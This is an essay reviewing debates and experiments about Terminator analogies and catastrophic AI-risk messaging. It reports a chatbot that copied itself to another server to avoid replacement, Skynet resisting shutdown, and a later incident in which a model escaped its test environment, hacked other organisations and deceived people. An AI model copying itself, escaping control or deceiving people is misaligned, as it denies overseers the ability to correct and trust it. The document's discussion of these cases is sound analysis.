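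Skynet attacks people in the films to protect itself, so the usual complaint about its hatred also gets the films wrong. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic at how fast it is learning and try to switch it off, and it attacks to prevent them. Skynet follows the same logic as Russell's coffee robot. Critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives a speech about how loathsome people are.

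The blogger's best evidence that the denial can mislead comes from a Vox article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." In it, Dylan Matthews described a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, and took "influence" to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example, and that the scenario "really is more like Terminator". He wasn't sure whether the headline's argument had caused the misreading or resulted from it.

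The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, credits the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to win support for tracking asteroids. But he also mentions that people had recently seen news of a comet hitting Jupiter, so the films dramatised something astronomers had just watched happen. Ord doubted that the success would transfer to other catastrophic risks.

A month later, Yglesias (2022) took up the argument in *The case for Terminator analogies*. He thought most people remembered only Arnold Schwarzenegger shooting at things, while the relevant part of the story is Skynet starting a nuclear war, which happens offscreen. He suggested that a safety researcher who is asked "Like the Terminator?" at a party should answer "Basically!" and immediately explain that the worry is Skynet, not androids with shotguns. He noted that few people will read Bostrom's book on superintelligence,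 and admitted that he had only skimmed it.

Yglesias also noticed that AI researchers who dismiss the danger resent the films for frightening people, and he took this as a sign that worried researchers should embrace the films. That inference is weak, because Yudkowsky resents them too. Yglesias conceded that he didn't know how much public awareness of the problem mattered.

### The plot beside the argument

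The films match the technical argument in some places and depart from it in others.

| In the films | In the argument about AI risk | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet is "a new order of intelligence" | A system becomes more capable than its makers | Good |
| The military hands it control of strategic weapons | People give AI control because it performs well and rivals have it too | Good, but a capable system might also seize control |
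| Skynet decides that all people are a threat | A system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival | Good |
| Operators try to switch it off, and it fights back | A system resists shutdown because it could not otherwise reach its goal | Good |
| It fires at Russia so that the Russians will strike its enemies in America | A system uses people as tools | Good |
| Skynet becomes self-aware | Consciousness makes no difference | Poor |
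| Humanoid soldiers hunt the survivors | A system needs no body | Poor |
| The human resistance eventually wins | A far more capable system would probably win quickly | Poor |
| Skynet sends a killer back in time | Nothing similar | None |

The Terminator films resemble the concerns about AI risk mostly in their backstory, while most of the differences are in the scenes people remember, so two people who both know the films can disagree about whether the comparison is accurate.

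The film's resemblance to the argument for AI risk doesn't make that argument correct. *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), a sceptical essay in Quanta Magazine, quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that an intelligent agent will realise "it needs to survive in order to achieve the goals we gave it". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replies that people don't work this way, since someone asked for a cup of coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources. The essay also describes a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to avoid replacement. The testers had told it to achieve its goal "at all cost" and had given it a document explaining how it might copy itself.

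Those instructions make the test poor evidence that chatbots want to live. They are less damaging to Hinton's argument, which starts from a goal that people have given the system. Mitchell's example is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person fetching coffee cares about many things besides coffee, and Russell worries that designers will fail to give a machine all those other concerns. It is fair to ask whether real systems will pursue goals as single-mindedly as Russell's toy robot, but films can't settle that question.

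Viewers can also learn the wrong lesson from the plot. In a column in The Daily News' *Will AI destroy humanity?* (2026), Rich Lowry calls AI doom implausible partly because, "having seen how that particular movie ends", we are unlikely to give AI control of nuclear weapons. Withholding that control is sensible, but a system that could break into computers or hire people might not need anyone's permission. Lowry adds that an AI without physical agency could presumably be unplugged, though he notes in brackets that Skynet turned on humanity after people tried to deactivate it.

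He makes a stronger argument when he asks what a hostile AI would do, since it would have to launch missiles, release a virus or act on the world in some other way. Advocates find this hard to answer well. Critics can find flaws in a detailed scenario, but listeners have nothing to picture if advocates say only that a cleverer system would find a way.

Yglesias points out that in the third *Terminator* film, the sabotage in *Terminator 2* has only delayed Skynet, because the American military competes with others and will not give up such research after one attack. This undercuts another tempting lesson viewers might draw from the second film, that a few brave people can prevent the disaster by blowing up the right laboratory.

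### Objections and answers

The researcher Anson Ho objected that the term "AI risk" covers too much. He said he would be very uncomfortable telling people that biased algorithms are like *The Terminator*, and that even a catastrophe might come from AI-assisted mass surveillance or a badly managed economic upheaval. In a follow-up post, skluug agreed and said the original post should have specified existential risk from AI with the wrong goals.

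Other readers pointed out that the films spend hours on gunfights with robots, so viewers learn that the danger comes from androids and that humans can win. The blogger, skluug, answered that a robot takeover was unlikely but easy to picture, and that nobody would feel comfortable waiting until there were robot armies to fight. Piper had compared AI risk to the cigarette company Philip Morris, but skluug doubted that this comparison would help anyone know what to imagine or whether to worry.

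The blogger conceded more on honesty. In the original post, the blogger called the usual denial "fundamentally dishonest", arguing that people should say what is true regardless of its effect on the audience. A reader replied that engineers and officials decide within moments whether an idea deserves their time, and may never consider one that sounds silly. Neither answer to the question is simply false, since the films resemble the real concern in some ways and differ from it in others. In the follow-up, the blogger withdrew the accusation as "too idealistic" and agreed that the best answer depends on the audience. The blogger also quoted a reader who regularly explained AI risk and found that the film made the danger feel more real to listeners. This reader had repeated many of the usual complaints about Skynet before first watching *Terminator 2*, and was surprised at how close it came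 to the real concern.

In 2024, Matthew Barnett objected to analogies for AI risk in general and included skluug's among his examples. Advocates often compare AI to a baby chimpanzee that may grow up to attack its owner. Barnett asked why they don't choose a golden retriever. Either animal shows that an outcome is possible, but the choice between them depends on what the speaker already believes, and the audience feels it has heard an argument. He wanted advocates to give detailed reasons instead. Barnett called his own forecast a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, but one reader replied that it also relied on intuition.

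Yudkowsky had made the deepest objection years earlier, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. A novelist has to choose one future and fill it with detail, and can never write "I don't know". The result is a very specific scenario that nobody has enough evidence to single out for discussion. Yudkowsky measures this evidence in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Singling out one scenario among $2^{100}$ takes 100 bits, and after 98 bits only four candidates remain. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to find a scenario worth considering, and a person who begins with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

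He also noticed that people who don't believe a film will come true still treat it as a precedent. They ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if citing a real war. In *My thoughts on AI safety*, the economics blogger Noah Smith accepts that a very smart AI might conceivably kill everyone and adds, perhaps half in jest, "I've seen the Terminator movies." Lowry draws the opposite conclusion from the same films.

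This objection doesn't refute skluug, who uses the film to illustrate two claims, not as evidence for them. But Yudkowsky thinks an illustration does damage too, because it determines which questions people ask. Someone who starts from a war between humans and robots will ask who would win, and may never ask how an AI comes to have one goal instead of another. He doesn't show that this happens more often than a film getting someone interested enough to ask how an AI gets its goals.

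### What experts on AI stories said

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars who had published on AI. The interviews took place online in the summer of 2020, and the scholars came from computing, engineering, literature, the social sciences and other fields. The researchers asked which stories about AI were common, how far they differed from reality, who was telling them and which were missing.

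The scholars cited *The Terminator* more often than any other film when discussing robot stories, followed by *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They felt that such stories distracted the public from what the technology can currently do, and almost all thought superintelligence was more fiction than reality. One predicted that the future would be "more like Google than like The Terminator". They wanted more stories about ordinary uses of AI, and one wondered how people would feel if their first AI story had been *WALL-E*, about a robot that cleans up after humanity.

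The study is good evidence that specialists dislike the film's influence, but it is weak evidence of what that influence is. Chubb and colleagues say they examined only what these professionals believed about the stories in circulation, not the stories themselves. They spoke to no members of the public. Their questions about dominant and missing stories also invited the complaint that the dominant ones were crowding out something better. The scholars were judging the prospects of superintelligence more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when scepticism was easier to defend.

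One scientist said that HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, had put the mission ahead of the crew's lives, and called this "an error of specification". That is almost exactly what Russell fears, and skluug uses HAL in the same way. So at least one specialist could find the technical argument in a famous film without an advocate's help.

### What advocates say now

In interviews since 2025, leading advocates have mostly continued to deny that the danger is a malicious AI, often without mentioning *The Terminator*. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that year. Soares told Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares* that he had seen the film but was "never really a movie guy", and that it is no easier to build malice into an AI than benevolence. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he said that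 the most likely result of superintelligence was the death of literally everyone, though not because the AIs would hate us. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by the sceptic Newport, quotes an interview in which Yudkowsky used a version of the old ant comparison, this time with a skyscraper.

Some arguments about AI risk now involve robots, which complicates the claim that the danger needs none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent systems to direct robots that weld and build, because whoever first has a robot economy will gain enormous military and economic power. In Rodriguez's summary of his view, this leads by default to human extinction, again without the AI hating people. The robots Kokotajlo describes resemble industrial workers more than the soldiers in The Terminator. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that AI in physical machines poses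 distinct risks that current safety methods don't sufficiently address. A superintelligent AI may still need only an internet connection to cause harm, but it could well have factories too.

Interviewers and critics still bring up the film themselves. Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, introduced Kokotajlo with the question "When will Skynet be fully operational?" Similar imagery appeared in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and Dario Amodei warned that AI might soon be able to take over the internet. Bengio spoke of hacking and persuasion. None of these dangers requires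 a robot, but VentureBeat illustrated Franzen's article with an AI-generated picture of a robot staring at knives.

Steven Greenhut replied to the warnings the same week in the R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. He correctly recalls that Skynet had no single plug to pull, and he quotes Bengio accurately. But his paraphrase of Hubinger's estimate gives "robots" a better than 10% chance of destroying the human race.

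## Experiments on catastrophic warnings about AI

Since 2024, several research groups have measured how audiences react to warnings about catastrophic AI risk, mostly using headlines, short messages and talks. Their results help test the distraction hypothesis, the idea that such warnings make people care less about AI's more ordinary harms.

### The charge and a philosopher's reply

In June 2023 *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They compared warnings of AI catastrophe to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar argument that year in *Scientific American*, asking readers to focus on real harm instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

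In *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the philosopher Huw Price replied to the editorial. His title sums up a rule of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers thought the real risk was nearer 1 in 100.

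The *Challenger* disaster killed seven people. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, which is 500,000 times higher than that limit. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the risk aside must be extremely sure that it is tiny, and that *Nature*'s editors had no grounds for such certainty. He is hardly neutral, since he co-founded the Cambridge centre CSER, but his argument doesn't depend on his being neutral.

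The argument is a good reason to study catastrophic risk, but it doesn't refute the charge of distraction. Someone could accept all of Price's numbers and still think that frightening headlines make readers care less about biased hiring software. Price is right that regulators will have to deal with both kinds of risk anyway, but that doesn't show how a warning about one affects readers' concern about the other.

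### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that question in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting any data and could not choose convenient ones afterwards.

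Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be the same across groups.

In the first experiment, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely a problem is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In the third they asked about all three.

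The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks a result that remained significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same, on a longer scale (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
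| The same, on a longer scale (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. In most comparisons, concern about immediate harms also rose slightly, which is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones.

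The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, when people who had read about catastrophe thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. This fits the idea of distraction, since a person who has just read about the end of humanity might well think a biased algorithm less serious. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual limit of 0.05. The correction is reasonable because Hoes and Gilardi tested 27 hypotheses in that experiment, and even if all the true effects were zero, one or two tests would have passed an uncorrected threshold by luck.

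The June experiment did not replicate the fall. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the one in May. It was also larger, and participants rated every statement instead of one picked at random. But a simple average of the two results is still a fall of about 0.15 points, which chance could explain, so a small effect remains possible. The article's title is slightly stronger than its text, in which Hoes and Gilardi report no "consistent" evidence of distraction.

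The rating scales may also have missed some distraction, because participants could rate every risk 10 out of 10 even though people have limited time and attention. Participants also rated the impact of catastrophic outcomes about the same as that of immediate harms, which is strange if they took the catastrophes literally.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans longer texts, excerpts from three articles about the severe dangers of AI, and asked for their views before and after reading. The readers came to see AI's effect on society as more negative and lost some confidence that testing can make AI safe. Their beliefs about whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other workers hardly changed, so the warnings neither displaced nor increased this more ordinary worry.

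The questions themselves may explain part of the loss of confidence in testing, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. The result about society is more reliable because they used the same question both times. If the reading did lower confidence in testing, that would be awkward for advocates who want companies to test models before releasing them.

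In their main experiment, with another 718 people, some participants read neutral articles that described AI in human terms, such as "how they think", and others read versions edited to avoid such terms. The wording made little or no difference to their opinions. Carpenter had found much the same when she compared "killer robots" with drier names for autonomous weapons. Hou and colleagues' readers did respond when the subject changed, rather than just the wording.

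### Money, searches and laws

Critics also worried about how the warnings would affect donors, journalists and legislators. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, said in October 2023 that playing down existing harms in favour of hypothetical ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

Her own organisation's funding did not suffer that year. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given it a five-year grant of $570,000. In August 2023, three months after the heads of the AI companies signed the statement on extinction, the foundation gave it $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. The foundation's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which works on similar problems, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work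 on present harms. Foundations take months to decide on grants, though, so some of these decisions may reflect what donors thought before the warnings.

Governments also continued to address AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October 2023, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later, is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four round tables on risk were about subjects connected with catastrophe. The organisers explained that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

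Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" were higher in the months after the warnings than before. Searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" were lower, which fits Simmons-Edler and colleagues' complaint that superintelligence had displaced autonomous weapons as a subject. But search figures can't show what caused either change. ChatGPT had just made AI famous, and interest in present harms might have grown faster without the warnings of extinction. The AI governance researcher who gathered most of these figures also admitted being closer to the people who warn of catastrophe.

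Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who had made the distraction argument, said after Hoes and Gilardi's article appeared that he had been wrong. He thought the argument was wrong about both policy and individual opinion. In his view, the executive order was an early case of the two groups of advocates benefiting from each other even though they did not want to work together.

### Which warnings make people want to act?

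Warnings of catastrophe may be a poor way to get people to act, even if they don't reduce other worries. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages about AI that would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

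They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four messages at a time, chose the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. In its simplest form, a message's score is

$$\frac{\text{times chosen as most compelling} - \text{times chosen as least compelling}}{\text{times shown}}.$$

Messages about jobs scored highest, closely followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last overall. *From catastrophic to concrete*, an online summary from the Centre for Future Generations, calls existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". That is an exaggeration, since the full paper reports that it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, and second to last in some other groups.

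This result doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's, because they compared catastrophe headlines with no headlines, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with each other. Suppose that 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs, 50% after reading about extinction and 20% after reading nothing. The extinction message would work well but still lose to the jobs message in a direct comparison. The two teams also measured different things. A person may become more worried about extinction and have no idea what to do about it, whereas a parent who worries about chatbots can at least think of asking for an age limit.

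Trippenbach and colleagues asked respondents which messages they found compelling, but did not measure whether they acted on them. Their own focus groups raise doubts about the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely connected them to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The message people find most compelling may therefore not be the one that brings them to a protest.

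Each theme had only three messages, so a single bad one could also lower its average a lot. The mental health theme would have averaged about zero without one message about an AI therapist, which did very badly. Other messages about extinction might do better than the three tested.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI. Another works for the campaign agency Blue State, and the fourth for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers say that early warnings of catastrophe moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want those warnings to fail. But people who design campaigns may be inclined to conclude that the choice of theme matters a lot. The researchers also hope that a public angry about jobs and chatbots will demand safety tests, audits and liability rules that would reduce catastrophic risk too.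 They admit that this might not happen, and that a government could satisfy the public with something small, such as parental controls.

That plan assumes talk of present harms doesn't distract people from catastrophic ones. Hoes and Gilardi's article gives detailed results only on whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unconnected with their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. They also discuss an apparent counterexample, the television film *The Day After* (1983), which showed a nuclear war and affected opinion about nuclear weapons. They reply that its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people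 remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, a film works best when it reminds people of a real event, which *The Terminator* cannot do.

Advocates disagree about whether public concern about AI is falling. Trippenbach and colleagues write that about 60% of the public worries about losing control of AI and that the figure has held steady. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the same foundation's research for a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Both can be right only if they refer to different questions. The essay's better evidence is about behaviour. In American towns, residents' meetings about data centres have had to move outdoors to fit everyone in, and the essay contrasts those crowds with the turnout at the largest AI safety protest. But the residents were objecting to a building near their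 homes, which draws people to meetings whatever the building is for.

### Making the danger concrete

The messages in Trippenbach and colleagues' test were very short, and an extinction warning may need more time. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then had a longer conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and the audience asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that the median estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

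The median makes the change look larger than it was, because the survey offered seven ranges to choose from and the median moved from one (40 to 60%) to the next (60 to 80%). The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both surveys, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 went up and 6 went down. People who had heard little about the subject moved most, with 9 out of 15 giving a higher estimate. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate, and two gave a lower one.

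The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their initial median estimate was ten times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely without outside interference. The survey had no comparison group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they had just heard an hour of discussion and guessed what the organisers were hoping for. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study. The survey is reasonable evidence that a long argument can raise newcomers' estimates, at least for that evening. It didn't ask about other harms from AI, so it can't test the distraction hypothesis.

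A pilot experiment by Wilson produced more dramatic figures, with 79% of participants saying they were more concerned after reading about catastrophic AI risk for an average of three minutes. But he asked people whether they had changed, which invites a polite yes. The Harvard audience gave estimates at the start and end of an hour, and most did not change theirs.

Another approach is to make a distant danger feel personal. In *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), participants described their own lives to an AI system, then spent about six minutes writing a story with it about how an event would affect them. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the event was a cut to science funding that led to a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. In the other, with 894 people, it was a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Neither experiment was about AI risk,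 but an attack on satellites is similarly unfamiliar and hard to picture.

The stories made both dangers feel closer. Compared with people who read a story written by experts, the average participant moved to about the 64th percentile in one experiment and the 65th in the other. The effects on policy opinions were less consistent. The average participant moved to about the 70th percentile in support for protecting satellites, but only to about the 56th in support for science funding. Compared with people who wrote about something unrelated, the change in support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that opinions on satellite security moved more because the subject is less polarising. AI is becoming more political, so warnings about it may also do little to change support for policies.

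Stories about a victim can also help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read about an AI danger such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition or the design of chemical weapons. Half of the stories followed one victim and the others gave statistics. Both kinds raised concern, but those about a victim raised it more, apparently because they were more vivid. The most effective story, and the only one set in the future, was about a person poisoned by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, so this approach can work even for a danger that hasn't happened yet. A story like this embodies the threat, in a sense, but through a victim rather than a robot.

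Trippenbach and colleagues found that emotional storytelling did worse than plain statements of risk. But their messages were too short to tell much of a story, and participants judged them against each other. In Ward's study, participants read a whole story and then reported how concerned they were.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as evidence of catastrophic risk. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, details had come out about the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment, hacked other organisations and deceived people. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with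 a simple account of the incident, and participants of both ideologies stopped treating catastrophic risk as scaremongering. Most had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

The August participants also began to mention films, including *The Terminator*, *2001* and *I, Robot*. The new script had acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, which probably encouraged them, but the comparison does not seem to have made them find the danger ridiculous. This gives some support to skluug's view that advocates can admit the resemblance, provided they can also point to something real.

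Engagious had no control group and changed several parts of the script at once, so the incident may not fully explain the result. A more important finding for campaigners is that participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies, such as government tests of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, advocates may be able to win support for the rules they want without convincing people that AI could kill everyone.

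### Pictures of robots

Experiments that vary the pictures are rare. In the most relevant one, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. All read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives, others that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity", and others both claims or neither. The researchers also varied the pictures. One group saw none, another saw an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri, a third saw two friendly household robots, and a fourth saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous robot from an *Avengers* film.

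The pictures had no significant effect by themselves on support for AI. With about 500 people in each picture group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 points or more on its scale from 0 to 4, so any average effect was probably small. But the pictures seemed to strengthen the effect of a matching text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film robots beside the warning, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw the Amazon and Apple products beside the hopeful message.

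That gap of about half a point makes the effect look bigger than it is. The experiment had 16 combinations of text and picture, with about 120 people in each. Even if neither the text nor the pictures had any effect, the highest and lowest of 16 such groups would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance. The gap also combines the effect of the text with that of the pictures. Bingaman and colleagues describe the interaction between text and pictures as small.

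Many advocates fear that a picture of the Terminator makes a serious warning look silly, and this result is still the best available test of that fear. People who saw such a picture beside the warning were the least supportive of AI of all 16 groups, which suggests that the picture slightly reinforced the warning rather than undermining it. But the survey asked whether people wanted to develop, fund or ban AI, not whether they believed the warning or respected the person giving it. Someone may dislike AI a little more after seeing Ultron and also take AI's critics less seriously.

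Bingaman and colleagues showed the pictures with a definition of a few lines, not a news article, and ran their survey more than two years before ChatGPT was released. They didn't ask about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, so their experiment can't show whether a robot picture distracts readers from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment can't show this either, because its participants read headlines without pictures.

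In a more recent experiment on robots as colleagues, *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate*, 178 people saw pictures of either more or less human-like robots. The human-like ones made no detectable difference to people's willingness to work with AI, but people rated them as less competent. If that applies to news pictures, a metal humanoid could make AI look less capable than it is, which would make the dangers of very capable software harder to explain.

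In an interview with the Reuters Institute, Maggie Mustaklem worried that robot pictures confuse readers about what AI is. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but a written definition can correct one of the misunderstandings she might have in mind. The FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) reports that, as part of research with 8,255 American adults, researchers asked people to define AI before and after reading one of several short definitions. Some people initially thought of AI as a sentient, autonomous being. The two best definitions helped people see AI as software that detects patterns in data and made them focus less on consciousness. So an editor who has to use a robot picture could at least add a caption explaining what AI is.

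All of these experiments showed people a picture or a text once and recorded their reactions almost immediately. Newspapers have printed pictures of robots beside stories about AI for years, and an effect too small to notice in one session could add up. Researchers can look for slow changes by surveying the same people repeatedly. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues did this with a national panel of Americans in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. The amount of technology news people followed predicted changes in their support for AI, while watching science fiction was related to such changes only under some conditions. But people choose their own news, and a panel survey can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the articles around them.
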